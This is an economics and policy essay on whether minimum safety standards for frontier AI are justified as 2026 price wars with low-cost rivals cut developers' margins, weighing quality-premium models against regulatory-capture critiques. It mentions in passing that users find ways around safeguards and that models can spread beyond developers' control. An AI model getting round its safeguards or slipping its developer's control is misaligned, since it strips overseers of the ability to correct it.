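# Minimum safety standards for AI when low-cost models undercut frontier prices

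## AI price cuts in 2026 and what a safety floor is

A safety floor for AI is a legal minimum level of safety, or of safety practice, that every covered developer must meet. It is a type of minimum quality standard, economists' term for a rule that bans selling below a set quality. Safety here means the work of keeping a model from causing serious harm: testing whether it can help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, blocking such uses, protecting the model from theft, and checking that it behaves as its developer intended.

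One argument for a safety floor is based on the dangers of AI. Another is based on prices, and it became stronger in 2026. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models at a given time, cut their prices steeply that year, while low-cost rivals, many of them Chinese, sold somewhat less capable models for a small fraction of the frontier price. If profits pay for safety work, a price war may reduce that work, and a floor might protect it.

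### What the models cost

Developers sell access to language models by the token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek defines a token in *Models & Pricing* as the smallest unit of text that a model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, according to Gordon (2026) in *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. Sellers quote one price for input, the text a customer sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. Below, "$5/$25" means $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

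At the start of summer 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, charged $10/$50 for Claude Fable 5, its strongest model on general sale. Its main competitor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The largest version, Sol, cost $5/$30 and the smallest, Luna, cost $1/$6, according to a timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026). On 24 July Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at $5/$25 and advertised it as close to Fable 5 "at half the price". Buyers could now get nearly the same ability for less, although no list price had changed. Opus 5 cost the same as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*.

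Six days later, OpenAI announced in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that it was cutting the price of Luna by 80%, to $0.20/$1.20, and of the mid-sized Terra by 20%. It left Sol's price unchanged until August, when it introduced a promotional price of $4/$20. On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost $4/$20. OpenAI charged $2/$10 for GPT-6 Sol, half the promotional price of the older Sol, and $0.10/$0.50 for GPT-6 Luna.

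List prices understate some of these cuts. A coding agent, a program that works through long tasks, sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step, and sellers charge much less for this repeated, "cached" input. Anthropic cut the cached rate by 60% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens per task. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* therefore estimates a saving of about 40% on typical work, twice the fall in the list price. List prices for the most capable models stayed the same for longer. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both came out in early September at $10/$50, although Anthropic cut the cached rate on Fable by three quarters. By late November OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for $8/$40.

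The low-cost rivals were already much cheaper. In July, Gordon reports, a million output tokens cost $50 from Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 (made by the Beijing company Moonshot AI), $4.40 from GLM-5.2 (made by Z.ai, also Chinese) and about $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. K3 may have hurt Fable the most, even though it was the most expensive of these rivals. Moonshot promised that K3 would perform close to Fable's level, and one independent ranking placed it first among all available models, so customers could buy something near the frontier for less than a third of Fable's price.

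By September the gap had narrowed from both sides. DeepSeek had raised the price of V4 Pro output to $1.98 per million tokens, and double that during peak hours on weekdays. Its new V4.1 Flash model cost 4 yuan (roughly 60 US cents) per million output tokens off-peak, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI was still not the cheapest seller, because other companies can run DeepSeek's models too. Doubleword, for example, offers the older V4 Flash at $0.09 per million input tokens and $0.18 per million output tokens.

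| Model and seller | Month of price (2026) | Dollars per million output tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Anthropic | July | 50.00 | Gordon |
| Claude Opus 5, Anthropic | July | 25.00 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | September | 20.00 | Anthropic |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI | July | 15.00 | Gordon |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI | September | 10.00 | OpenAI |
| GLM-5.2, Z.ai | July | 4.40 | Gordon |
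| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | September | 1.98 to 3.96 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek | September | 0.66 to 1.32 | DeepSeek |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | September | 0.50 | OpenAI |

Some models write long stretches of working before they answer, so a model with a low price per token can cost more per task than one with a higher price (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026, *The Price of Progress*).

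### Why the rivals can charge so little

Engineering explains much of the low price of Chinese models. Many Chinese developers use a mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into parts and runs only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and uses 13 billion of them at a time, or under 5%. Estimates from the Swiss bank UBS, reported by TechNode, put the share at up to about 10% for some Chinese models of this type and 15% to 30% for some American ones. UBS also estimates that the leading Chinese providers keep their chips busy more than 70% of the time, compared with 40% to 50% across the industry, and that their models may cost a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. Electricity is also cheaper in China than in many parts of the United States. American export controls may have helped too, since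 laboratories without the best chips had to get more out of weaker ones.

Open weights push prices down further. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it. Companies that host such a model did not pay to train it, so Gundlach and colleagues expect them to charge little more than the cost of the computing. Unlike Anthropic, a firm running Kimi on rented machines does not have to recover research spending from its customers.

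Chinese firms also accept thinner margins to win customers. UBS estimates that they charge 10% to 20% of foreign prices and still keep 20% to 40% of revenue after the direct cost of serving customers (their gross margin). If that is right, their prices cover that cost, and a frontier developer cannot simply wait for them to run out of money.

The disputed part of the explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of these firms' development strategy, CyberScoop reported. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious'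 AI distillation*, describes one alleged method, in which the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers, in breach of the sellers' terms. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security.

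China rejected the charge the next day, and its foreign ministry called it unfounded. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the commerce ministry said that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and that China would retaliate if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese firms. The article adds that the agencies that made the charge published no evidence and themselves accepted distillation as a legitimate research method.

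Neither government has established how much of the low price comes from copying. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the American disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI sector. The answer would affect policy because better account checks and court action could reduce a price advantage that came from copying, but would do nothing about one that came from sparse architectures and keeping chips in heavy use.

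### A floor and its neighbours

A safety floor is a legal minimum that everyone it covers must meet, as with a ban on selling cars without seat belts. An AI version might require every developer of models above some capability to test whether those models could help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model whose safeguards fail. Developers would not need permission to release a model, but they would break the law if the model or its testing fell short.

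Licensing bans supply without prior official permission. A surgeon may not operate without a licence, however skilled. Under an AI licence, a developer would need an agency's approval before release. Most licences include a minimum standard, such as an examination, but they also require approval, and the body that grants it can be slow or favour incumbents.

Certification is an official or private quality mark, such as an organic food label, that informs buyers without banning uncertified suppliers. A disclosure duty requires sellers to publish facts and leaves others to judge them, so a restaurant that must print calorie counts can still serve any dish. Liability sets no safety level in advance but makes sellers pay for harm afterwards, as when the maker of a faulty heater compensates a family whose house burned down. The prospect of paying encourages care if the maker has enough money to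 pay.

These instruments overlap in practice. For example, a law can require developers to publish a safety plan and fine them for breaking it. The disclosure duty then works much like a safety floor that each company sets for itself.

### From price cuts to a floor

How a price cut affects safety depends on what the lost revenue was paying for. In a hypothetical case, a developer charges $10 per million tokens, and $7 covers the full cost of supplying the model as it is, including research, safety work and an ordinary return to investors. If buyers can see exactly how safe the model is, the other $3 is rent, meaning profit beyond what the firm needs to keep supplying the model at its current quality. A rival that forces the price down to $7 then transfers that $3 to customers without reducing safety.

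Buyers of AI can rarely tell how thoroughly a model was tested, so a developer could skimp on testing and keep the savings. The risk of losing profitable business if customers found out restrains it. A quality premium is the part of the price above production cost that makes maintaining quality more profitable than secretly cutting it. If competition eliminates that premium, it also removes the restraint. A company's accounts do not distinguish the premium from economic rent.

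An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, though they bought nothing and sold nothing. Customers have little reason to pay for preventing this, so even a very profitable developer may spend too little on it. That gives a reason for a floor at any price level, with or without a price war. The argument from price cuts is a separate one, and it runs in four steps:

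1. Cheap rivals force frontier developers to accept lower margins.
2. Those margins pay for safety work.
3. As margins fall, developers do less safety work.
4. A legally binding floor restores it.

Prices fell, but margins may not have fallen as far. OpenAI credited its July cut to efficiency, giving as examples rewritten low-level code that lowered the cost of serving Sol by 20% and a series of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. Those gains are too small to account for Luna's 80% price cut, though OpenAI did not present them as the whole explanation. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on standard tests fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and that better algorithms contributed more to the fall than either cheaper hardware or competition. Luna's price fell fivefold in five weeks. Costs seldom drop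 that quickly, so the launch price probably included a good deal of margin that OpenAI then gave up.

The pressure came from both Chinese and American competitors. Customers were switching to Chinese models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026), and Woolf points to an OpenAI chart on which Luna at its old price would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro. Woolf also sees a tit-for-tat between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would have put pressure on both even without a foreign rival.

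Higher usage may make up for thinner margins. Vercel runs a gateway that routes customers' requests to many models. Woolf reports that the average cost of a token on it fell to 43% of its April level while total spending rose, so usage must have grown more than 2.3 times. *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* (Mills, 2026) cites a similar finding by the trading firm Citadel Securities for AI spending overall. Higher spending brings in more revenue, but every extra token also costs money to serve. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, that the price war was eroding both companies' ability to profit.

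It is also uncertain whether lower margins lead companies to do less safety work. A company funded by investors can pay for safety research while it makes losses, and one under pressure can cut marketing before it cuts testing. Opus 5.5 is a small piece of evidence against this link. Anthropic sold it for less than Opus 5 and, by its own account, gave it stronger safeguards, of a class previously reserved for Fable 5.1. But one release early in a price war cannot show what a company would do after several years of low profits.

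The last step is the hardest to put into law. Regulators would need a way to tell safe models from unsafe ones, a rule that small developers could afford to follow, and a way to enforce it against the sellers who set the low price. A floor that bound only American companies would raise their costs without changing the price of Chinese open-weight models, which would widen the price gap that caused the problem.

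## The case for a floor: margins sustain quality, and price cutting removes them

Economists argue that margins can support safety work even if companies aren't generous and don't set profits aside for testing. A company that charges a premium for quality loses that premium if customers catch it cutting quality, so it has an incentive to maintain quality. Without this argument, the claim that margins pay for safety work can sound like special pleading by expensive companies.

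### Why hidden quality needs a margin

Klein and Leffler made the case for the quality premium in 1981. If the price of a car repair only just covers the cost of doing it well, a shop that cheats keeps the savings until customers find out and leave. It then loses only work that would have earned no profit if done well.

A lasting profit should attract newcomers who compete it away. According to Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, Klein and Leffler suggested that firms use up the profit by competing in other ways, such as by advertising to establish a brand. The premium later pays back this spending.

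### Shapiro's price

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out how large the premium has to be. He wrote the paper for the US Federal Trade Commission and published a later version in 1983. In his model, each firm makes one item per period and chooses its quality, q, at a cost c(q) that rises with quality. Buyers cannot see quality in advance, so they expect the quality the firm sold last time. The law sets a minimum quality, q0, and the interest rate per period is r.

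Nobody may sell items below the minimum quality, q0, so buyers of minimum-quality items can't be cheated, and competition pushes the price down to cost, c(q0). Two conditions then determine the price of better items, p(q).

An established firm must not gain by cheating. If it keeps its quality up, it earns p(q) − c(q) now and in every later period, and that stream is worth (1 + r)/r times as much today. If it cheats, it makes an item of minimum quality, sells it at the high price, pockets p(q) − c(q0) and leaves the market. Honesty pays at least as well when

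(1 + r)/r × [p(q) − c(q)] ≥ p(q) − c(q0),

which rearranges to p(q) ≥ c(q) + r(c(q) − c(q0)).

A newcomer must not profit by entering either. It has no reputation, so it has to sell its first good item at the price of a bad one and loses c(q) − c(q0). After that it earns p(q) − c(q) in every period, a stream worth [p(q) − c(q)]/r. If the stream were worth more than the initial loss, new firms would keep arriving and push the price down. Entry stops when

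p(q) ≤ c(q) + r(c(q) − c(q0)).

The price can be neither below this amount nor above it, so

p(q) = c(q) + r(c(q) − c(q0)).

The last term, r(c(q) − c(q0)), is the quality premium. It grows with the gap between the cost of good work and the cost of the worst work a firm can legally sell.

### What raising the minimum does

Suppose r is 0.2, a good item costs 10 to make, and the cheapest legal item costs 2. The price of the good item is then 10 + 0.2 × 8 = 11.6. A firm that cheats makes 9.6 once. A firm that stays honest makes 1.6 per period forever, which is also worth 9.6, so cheating gains it nothing. A newcomer loses 8 on its first item and then earns 1.6 per period, which is worth 8.

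The government now raises the minimum, so that the cheapest legal item costs 6.

| | Minimum item costs 2 | Minimum item costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the good item | 11.6 | 10.8 |
| Quality premium per item | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Newcomer's start-up loss | 8 | 4 |
| One-off gain from cheating | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Value of an established reputation | 9.6 | 4.8 |

In this model a floor makes cheating less profitable, so good firms need less profit to stay honest. It does not restore their margins. Buyers of good items save 0.8 each. Buyers who wanted the cheapest item lose because nobody may sell it any more, and Shapiro shows that even the best possible minimum leaves some of them worse off. Established firms also lose, because the new rule halves the value of the reputations they paid 8 to build under the old one, which Shapiro calls a capital loss.

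In the same example, a floor could preserve quality during a price war. Suppose competition pushes the price of the good item from 11.6 to 11 and everyone expects it to stay there. If the minimum item costs 2 to make, cheating brings in 9 and honesty is worth only 6, so firms let their quality drop. Raising the cost of the minimum item to 6 reduces the gain from cheating to 5, while honesty is still worth 6, so the good firms keep up their quality at the lower price.

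The premium also depends on how quickly buyers notice bad quality. Shapiro treats slow or unlikely detection as equivalent to a higher r, and gives safety features as an example of something buyers may struggle to judge even after purchase. If customers have only a one-in-four chance of noticing in each period, the premium in the example quadruples from 1.6 to 6.4, and the price rises to 16.4. A floor then lowers the price more, because raising the cost of the minimum item to 6 would take off 3.2, compared with 0.8 when buyers notice at once.

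Customers can rarely judge AI safety testing. *Vertical Product Differentiation When Quality Is Unobservable to Buyers* (Orosel and Zauner, 2004) models a product whose quality buyers may never learn from using it, such as vegetables with pesticide that only a testing agency can detect. In each period, there is some chance that a cheating firm is exposed and has to leave the market. Under certain conditions, the market offers only the highest and lowest quality, or only the lowest, even when buyers would pay what better products cost to make, because those products must also sell at a premium above that cost.

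Shapiro's result depends on his assumptions, as do those of Leland (1979), who took the supply of each quality as given, and Ronnen (1991), who studied two competing firms. No firm cheats in Shapiro's market. Panzar and Savage (2011), in *Does a Minimum Quality Standard Always Reduce the Price of High Quality*, let costs vary unpredictably, so some firms with good reputations cheat in bad years. A higher minimum still cuts a newcomer's start-up loss, which lowers the price of good items. But it also makes bad years more expensive, because a struggling firm can no longer save as much by cutting quality, so good items must sell for more to make a reputation worth building. The net effect on price can go either way, and Panzar and Savage conclude that only evidence can settle it. When the cost swings are small, Shapiro's formula still holds.

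### When competition destroys the premium

Shapiro's price is stable only if no firm undercuts it. He assumed that buyers distrust any newcomer who charges less, and conceded in the 1983 version that these expectations are "not fully rational". Kranton asks what happens when buyers' expectations are rational.

In her model, two or more firms compete for the same customers. In each period the firms set prices, customers choose a firm, and each firm then decides whether to make a good item or a bad one. Everyone learns the quality of the items at the end of the period, and if a firm cheated, customers never again pay it more than the price of a bad item.

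Kranton's main point is that today's price does not affect the temptation to cheat. Cheating saves the difference in cost between a good item and a bad one, which is 8 in the example whether the item sells for 11.6 or 10.5. The profit a firm expects later keeps it honest. A firm can therefore cut its price for one period, and customers can rightly believe that it will still deliver good quality, because it wants to sell to them again at the higher price. The cut draws customers from rivals and is profitable if enough of them stay.

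Every firm has the same opportunity, so the price cannot settle at the level that sustains quality. Below that level, firms have no lasting reason to keep quality up. Kranton concludes that a market in which every firm reliably makes good products cannot exist under these conditions, even though customers are well informed and want such products.

The result requires that a price cut wins enough lasting customers and does not make the firm's sales more erratic. Erratic sales matter because a firm with unusually many customers today is more tempted to cheat them. The AI market meets these conditions only in part. Business customers who send requests through a gateway such as Vercel's can change models easily, so a price cut may win few customers who stay. But easy switching also makes sales more erratic, and in Kranton's formula the premium rises in proportion to the ratio of a firm's peak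 market share to its average share. In the example, a firm whose peak share is twice its average would need a premium of 3.2 instead of 1.6.

Kranton uses this result to explain the medieval guilds. German butchers' guilds banned their members from pumping water into an animal's lungs to add weight, and guilds fined or expelled people who broke such rules. They also restricted output, such as by forbidding work after nightfall. Kranton argues that inspection alone would not have been enough, because something also had to stop competition from driving down the price. She acknowledges that the evidence from modern industries is thin, though one study linked low profits at US airlines to worse safety.

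Unlike a guild, a safety floor does not limit output or hold up prices. On Kranton's logic, it would set the lowest quality that a price war could cause. If the minimum item costs 6, firms that lose their premium would fall back to that item and nothing worse. If the law required the good item, cheating would save nothing, and the price could fall to 10 without harm. Any safety work beyond the legal minimum would still be exposed to competition, so a low floor would protect little of what the most careful developers now do.

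### Developers who cut corners to keep up

In writing about AI, the argument is usually about speed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, gives an early and careful statement of it. Testing a system takes time and staff that a developer could use to release it sooner. If being first is worth more than being second, a developer can get ahead by skimping on testing, and the rivals it passes then skimp as well. They all end up in roughly the same order as before, with riskier systems than any of them wanted.

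Askell and colleagues analyse this as a game in which each developer chooses whether to develop responsibly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers earn 6 each if both test thoroughly and 3 each if both skimp. If only one skimps, it earns 8 and its careful rival earns 1. Skimping earns a developer 2 more whatever its rival does, so both skimp and earn 3. If a law fines developers 3 for skimping, then skimping earns 5 against a careful rival and 0 against a careless one, while testing still earns 6 or 1. Both developers then test and earn 6, twice as much as before.

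This is what supporters mean when they say that a common rule frees careful developers. Developers have tried to get the same effect by promising restraint. In its Charter, OpenAI wrote that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", a passage that *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) cites in arguing for joint safety research. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, and rivals may not believe it, whereas a law binds every company it covers.

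Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, legal liability and market pressure keep them from racing to the bottom on safety. They say these forces have together raised the minimum level of safety in older industries to one that regulators and consumers generally accept. They expect all three to work less well for AI, because customers cannot assess a neural network, a disaster could cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and regulators may not understand the technology well enough to write good rules. Companies can also move abroad to escape national rules.

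The race argument does not apply directly to the price cuts of 2026. Askell and colleagues use a price war as an example of a contest that hurts companies and mostly helps consumers. A price war becomes a safety problem only if developers respond by testing less. The argument also holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage, and they accept that this may not be true for AI. Cheap models that arrive a few months behind the frontier make first place less valuable, which should weaken the race. They also put more competitors close behind the leader, which Askell and colleagues expect to make the race worse. We can't tell from theory alone which effect is larger.

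There is some direct evidence that people behave as the argument predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind that paid them more, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the riskier kind. The game leaves out much of what restrains a real company, such as lawyers, large customers and staff who may resign. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one expert predicted that market forces would push firms to release models even when they knew that serious harm was probable. This is an informed opinion and does not show that any company has done so.

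*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) turned the concern into a proposal for minimum safety standards. Its 24 contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper argues that industry self-regulation is a useful start but probably not enough, for reasons that have little to do with prices. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, users keep finding ways around safeguards, and a model can spread beyond its developer's control through theft, copying or open release. Since nobody can reliably recall a model that has spread, the rules need to apply before release.

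Anderljung and colleagues propose a floor with four parts. Developers would test models for dangerous abilities and controllability, and have outside experts check the results. They would follow a standard procedure for deciding, based on the risk found, how to release a model or whether to release it at all. After release, they would monitor it for new dangers. A supervisory authority could publicly name developers that broke the rules, fine them and, in extreme cases, bar them from the market. The proposal would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, and only where other rules looked inadequate. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

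The competitive part of the argument now has wide support among researchers. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, states that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk, for instance by delaying a release for more tests, may lose ground to faster rivals. Governments may face the same trade-off if they think other countries are being less careful. The report deliberately recommends no policy. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) concludes from the same reasoning that policymakers should not rely on industry to regulate itself.

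The race argument and Shapiro's model differ on who gains from a floor. In the race, a floor spares developers a contest none of them wanted, so all of them should welcome it. In Shapiro's market, a floor lowers the price of good products and halves the value of an established name, so leading firms should oppose it. Both effects could be at work in AI. A frontier developer that campaigns for a floor may expect relief from the race to outweigh the lost value of its reputation, or it may expect a benefit that neither account includes, such as a rule its cheaper rivals cannot afford to follow.

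### Harm to people who bought nothing

Reputation protects customers who can take their business elsewhere, but not bystanders. In the models of Klein and Leffler, of Shapiro, and of Kranton, firms stay honest because a cheated customer would find out and leave. A criminal who uses an AI model to attack a hospital has no reason to leave. Panzar and Savage therefore exclude harm to bystanders from their model and mention it as a separate motive for setting standards.

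Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens because of a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger the driver as well as pedestrians, who had no say in the choice of car, so drivers' concern for their own safety gives pedestrians some protection. An AI safeguard against helping with weapons does almost nothing for the customer, so outsiders get no such protection from customers' self-interest.

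Suppose a safeguard that costs 1 per item and protects only outsiders is added to Shapiro's example. At a price of 11.6, a firm that includes it earns 0.6 per item, and a firm that leaves it out earns 1.6. Customers don't penalize the omission, so a firm that cares only about profit drops the safeguard even when its premium is intact. If the law requires the safeguard in every item, the good item costs 11 to make and the minimum item costs 3. The premium stays at 1.6, so the price of the good item rises to 12.6. The floor in the earlier example protected buyers and made good products cheaper, whereas this one raises the price of every product by the cost of the safeguard.

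Price cuts can still affect outsiders if companies do more for them than profit requires. Askell and colleagues think companies do, because the people who run and staff them care about the effects of their work. A developer with spare money can act on that concern, and a price war leaves it with less. This link between margins and safety depends on how managers choose to use spare profit, which no model of reputation can predict.

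## The case against a floor: standards protect established firms

The leading AI developers are asking for rules on their own products, which companies usually oppose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlines a federal law that would require developers to assess risks, submit to audits, let outside evaluators work inside the company and keep to limits on speed. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot.

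That charge combines two claims, that the companies want the rule because it would make them money and that the rule would weaken competition. Either can be true without the other. A car maker that already fits airbags might lobby for an airbag law just to hurt a cheaper rival, and the law could still save lives and leave plenty of car makers in the market. An official with no stake in the industry could write a rule so expensive that only two companies can afford to comply.

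### Why regulators end up serving an industry

Regulatory capture happens when regulation meant to protect the public ends up serving the industry it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, concluding that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

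Unequal stakes explain much of established firms' influence over regulation. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings each of two companies $50 million a year. No customer will spend a day fighting over a dollar, but each company will pay for lobbyists. Regulators of a new technology also lack expertise and have to ask the industry for it. Dickinson therefore expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

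American aviation is a standard example of regulation protecting established firms. In 40 years the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier (*Against AI regulatory capture*, The Alpena News, 2026). The board could keep new airlines out because they needed its permission to fly. A safety floor requires no such permission, so it gives officials less power to exclude new firms. Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases would bring a floor closer to the aviation model.

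### Profiting from a rule that costs rivals more

A company can gain from a rule even if it never influences the regulator. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a costly rule benefits a company if the rule raises the market price by more than it raises the company's own cost per item.

Suppose a large developer sells 100 items that cost it $9 each, and several small developers sell 10 items each at a cost of $10. The small developers' cost sets the price at $10, so the large developer earns $100. A new law then makes every developer spend $20 on audits, which adds $0.20 to the large developer's cost per item and $2 to a small developer's. If customers still need what the small developers make and buy as much as before, the price rises to $12. The large developer now earns $280 after paying for its audit, without having to sell at a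 loss or drive anyone out of business.

The gain depends on the law covering the firms that set the price. If a foreign seller outside the law keeps selling the item at 10, the price stays there and the small domestic firms close. The large developer then earns only 80, unless it picks up some of their customers. An American law that did not cover cheap Chinese open-weight models could therefore hurt the companies that lobbied for it. A law that kept those models out of the American market would fit Salop and Scheffman's account much better.

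Higher prices might also protect quality. Kranton argued that by limiting output, medieval guilds preserved the price premium that kept their members honest. A floor that drove out cheap rivals could do the same for AI developers. Supporters who hope a floor will restore the margins that pay for safety work are therefore relying on the reduced competition that critics object to. If a floor did not reduce competition, only the threat of punishment would make developers do that work.

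### When removing bad sellers hurts buyers

Critics can also argue that buyers lose even when a standard removes bad sellers. Berk and van Binsbergen (2018), in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, model a service that only a few people have the skill to provide. Charlatans know they lack that skill but offer the service anyway. Customers can't tell for certain who is genuine, but they use a signal, such as an exam grade, to estimate how likely each seller is to be.

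In an example with invented numbers that fits the paper's simplest case, every customer values the genuine service at 100, and a charlatan's service is worth nothing.

1. Customers already avoid the least convincing sellers, so the market sets a standard of its own. Suppose the weakest seller who still finds a customer has a 10% chance of being genuine. That seller can charge nothing, and the customer gains 10 on average.
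2. Better sellers must leave their customers a gain of 10 as well, or those customers would switch. A seller with a 60% chance of being genuine therefore charges 50, and one with a 90% chance charges 80. Prices already allow for the risk of meeting a charlatan.
3. The government bars everyone whose chance is below 30%. The remaining sellers are better on average, and the average price rises to match. Customers pay more and get more, so this change alone would leave them no worse off.
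4. There are now fewer sellers than customers, and nobody at the bottom of the market holds prices down. Customers bid against each other until they pay everything the service is worth to them.

| Seller's chance of being genuine | Price before the standard | Price after | Customer's average gain before | Customer's average gain after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | not allowed to sell | 10 | none |
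| 60% | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

The seller with a 60% chance is no better than before and costs 10 more. A perfect test that exposed every charlatan would have the same result, because the few genuine sellers could each charge 100. In this model, certification, which publishes the results without banning anyone, hurts customers as much as licensing does.

Berk and van Binsbergen find that even when some customers value the service more than others, a minimum standard makes customers worse off as a group if the skill is scarce enough. Skilled sellers gain, which may explain why trade groups lobby for high standards. Customers and sellers combined still lose, because some skilled people fail the test and cannot work. The one exception is a market that would collapse without a standard, and even there customers do best with the lowest standard that keeps the market going.

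Applied to AI, the economic model supports the case against a floor, because a floor would stop buyers from knowingly choosing a cheap, thinly tested system at a price that reflects the risk. But the economic model fits AI poorly. It assumes that customers judge the odds correctly, which AI buyers can rarely do for safety testing. It also assumes that each seller can serve only one customer, so removing sellers creates a shortage. A software company can serve millions, so removing half the developers would raise prices only if the rest had too few chips or stopped competing hard.

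The charlatans model also assumes a fixed number of skilled sellers, as Berk and van Binsbergen (2017) state explicitly in an earlier draft, so higher prices attract no additional good sellers. In Leland's model they do, which is why a standard can help buyers, although Leland also found that an industry that sets its own standard tends to set it too high. Safety testing is probably closer to Leland's model over several years, since developers can hire and train more testers, and closer to the charlatans model in the short run. Neither model covers harm to outsiders, so the charlatans model gives no reason to oppose a rule that protects them.

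A floor could also raise costs while removing very little danger. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a developer that must meet a visible requirement, such as documentation, before customers will buy. A regulator can later fine the developer for harm only if someone produces evidence, much of which the developer controls. In the model, the developer meets the requirement exactly and does less about the danger than society would want.

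In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, there is a 60% chance of harm if the developer does nothing, and preventing the harm entirely would be worth the cost. A developer whose customers find it hard to switch reduces the chance only to 37%. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero. Without such audits, a floor would make small firms pay for paperwork and give the public little safety. Burnat and Davidson add that companies can capture auditors too.

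### Licences and open models

In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted by Brookings in *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that June with *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an essay on the site now called AI as Normal Technology.

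Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that governments could enforce a licence. Malicious developers would ignore it, and officials who tried to catch them by watching data centres would need ever more intrusive surveillance as training became cheaper. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open language models, cost less than $1 million to train. They argued that a licence required above some threshold of computing power would work for a few years at most.

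Narayanan and Kapoor also expected licensing to concentrate the industry and make AI riskier. If thousands of applications run on one company's model, a flaw in it exposes all of them, and a job applicant whom that model rejects may be rejected everywhere. Licensed companies could also dismiss critics as outsiders who don't understand the technology. They wrote that lobbying for licences "can be seen as regulatory capture", and they preferred that many academics, companies and non-profits build and test advanced models.

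The two objections are in tension, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not shut anyone out. Both can hold if law-abiding small firms obey the licence while criminals and foreign developers ignore it, which would be the worst outcome for competition and safety. Much of the essay argues against requiring official permission, so it applies less to a floor that doesn't require it. The concern about market concentration still applies, because audits and tests cost money under either system.

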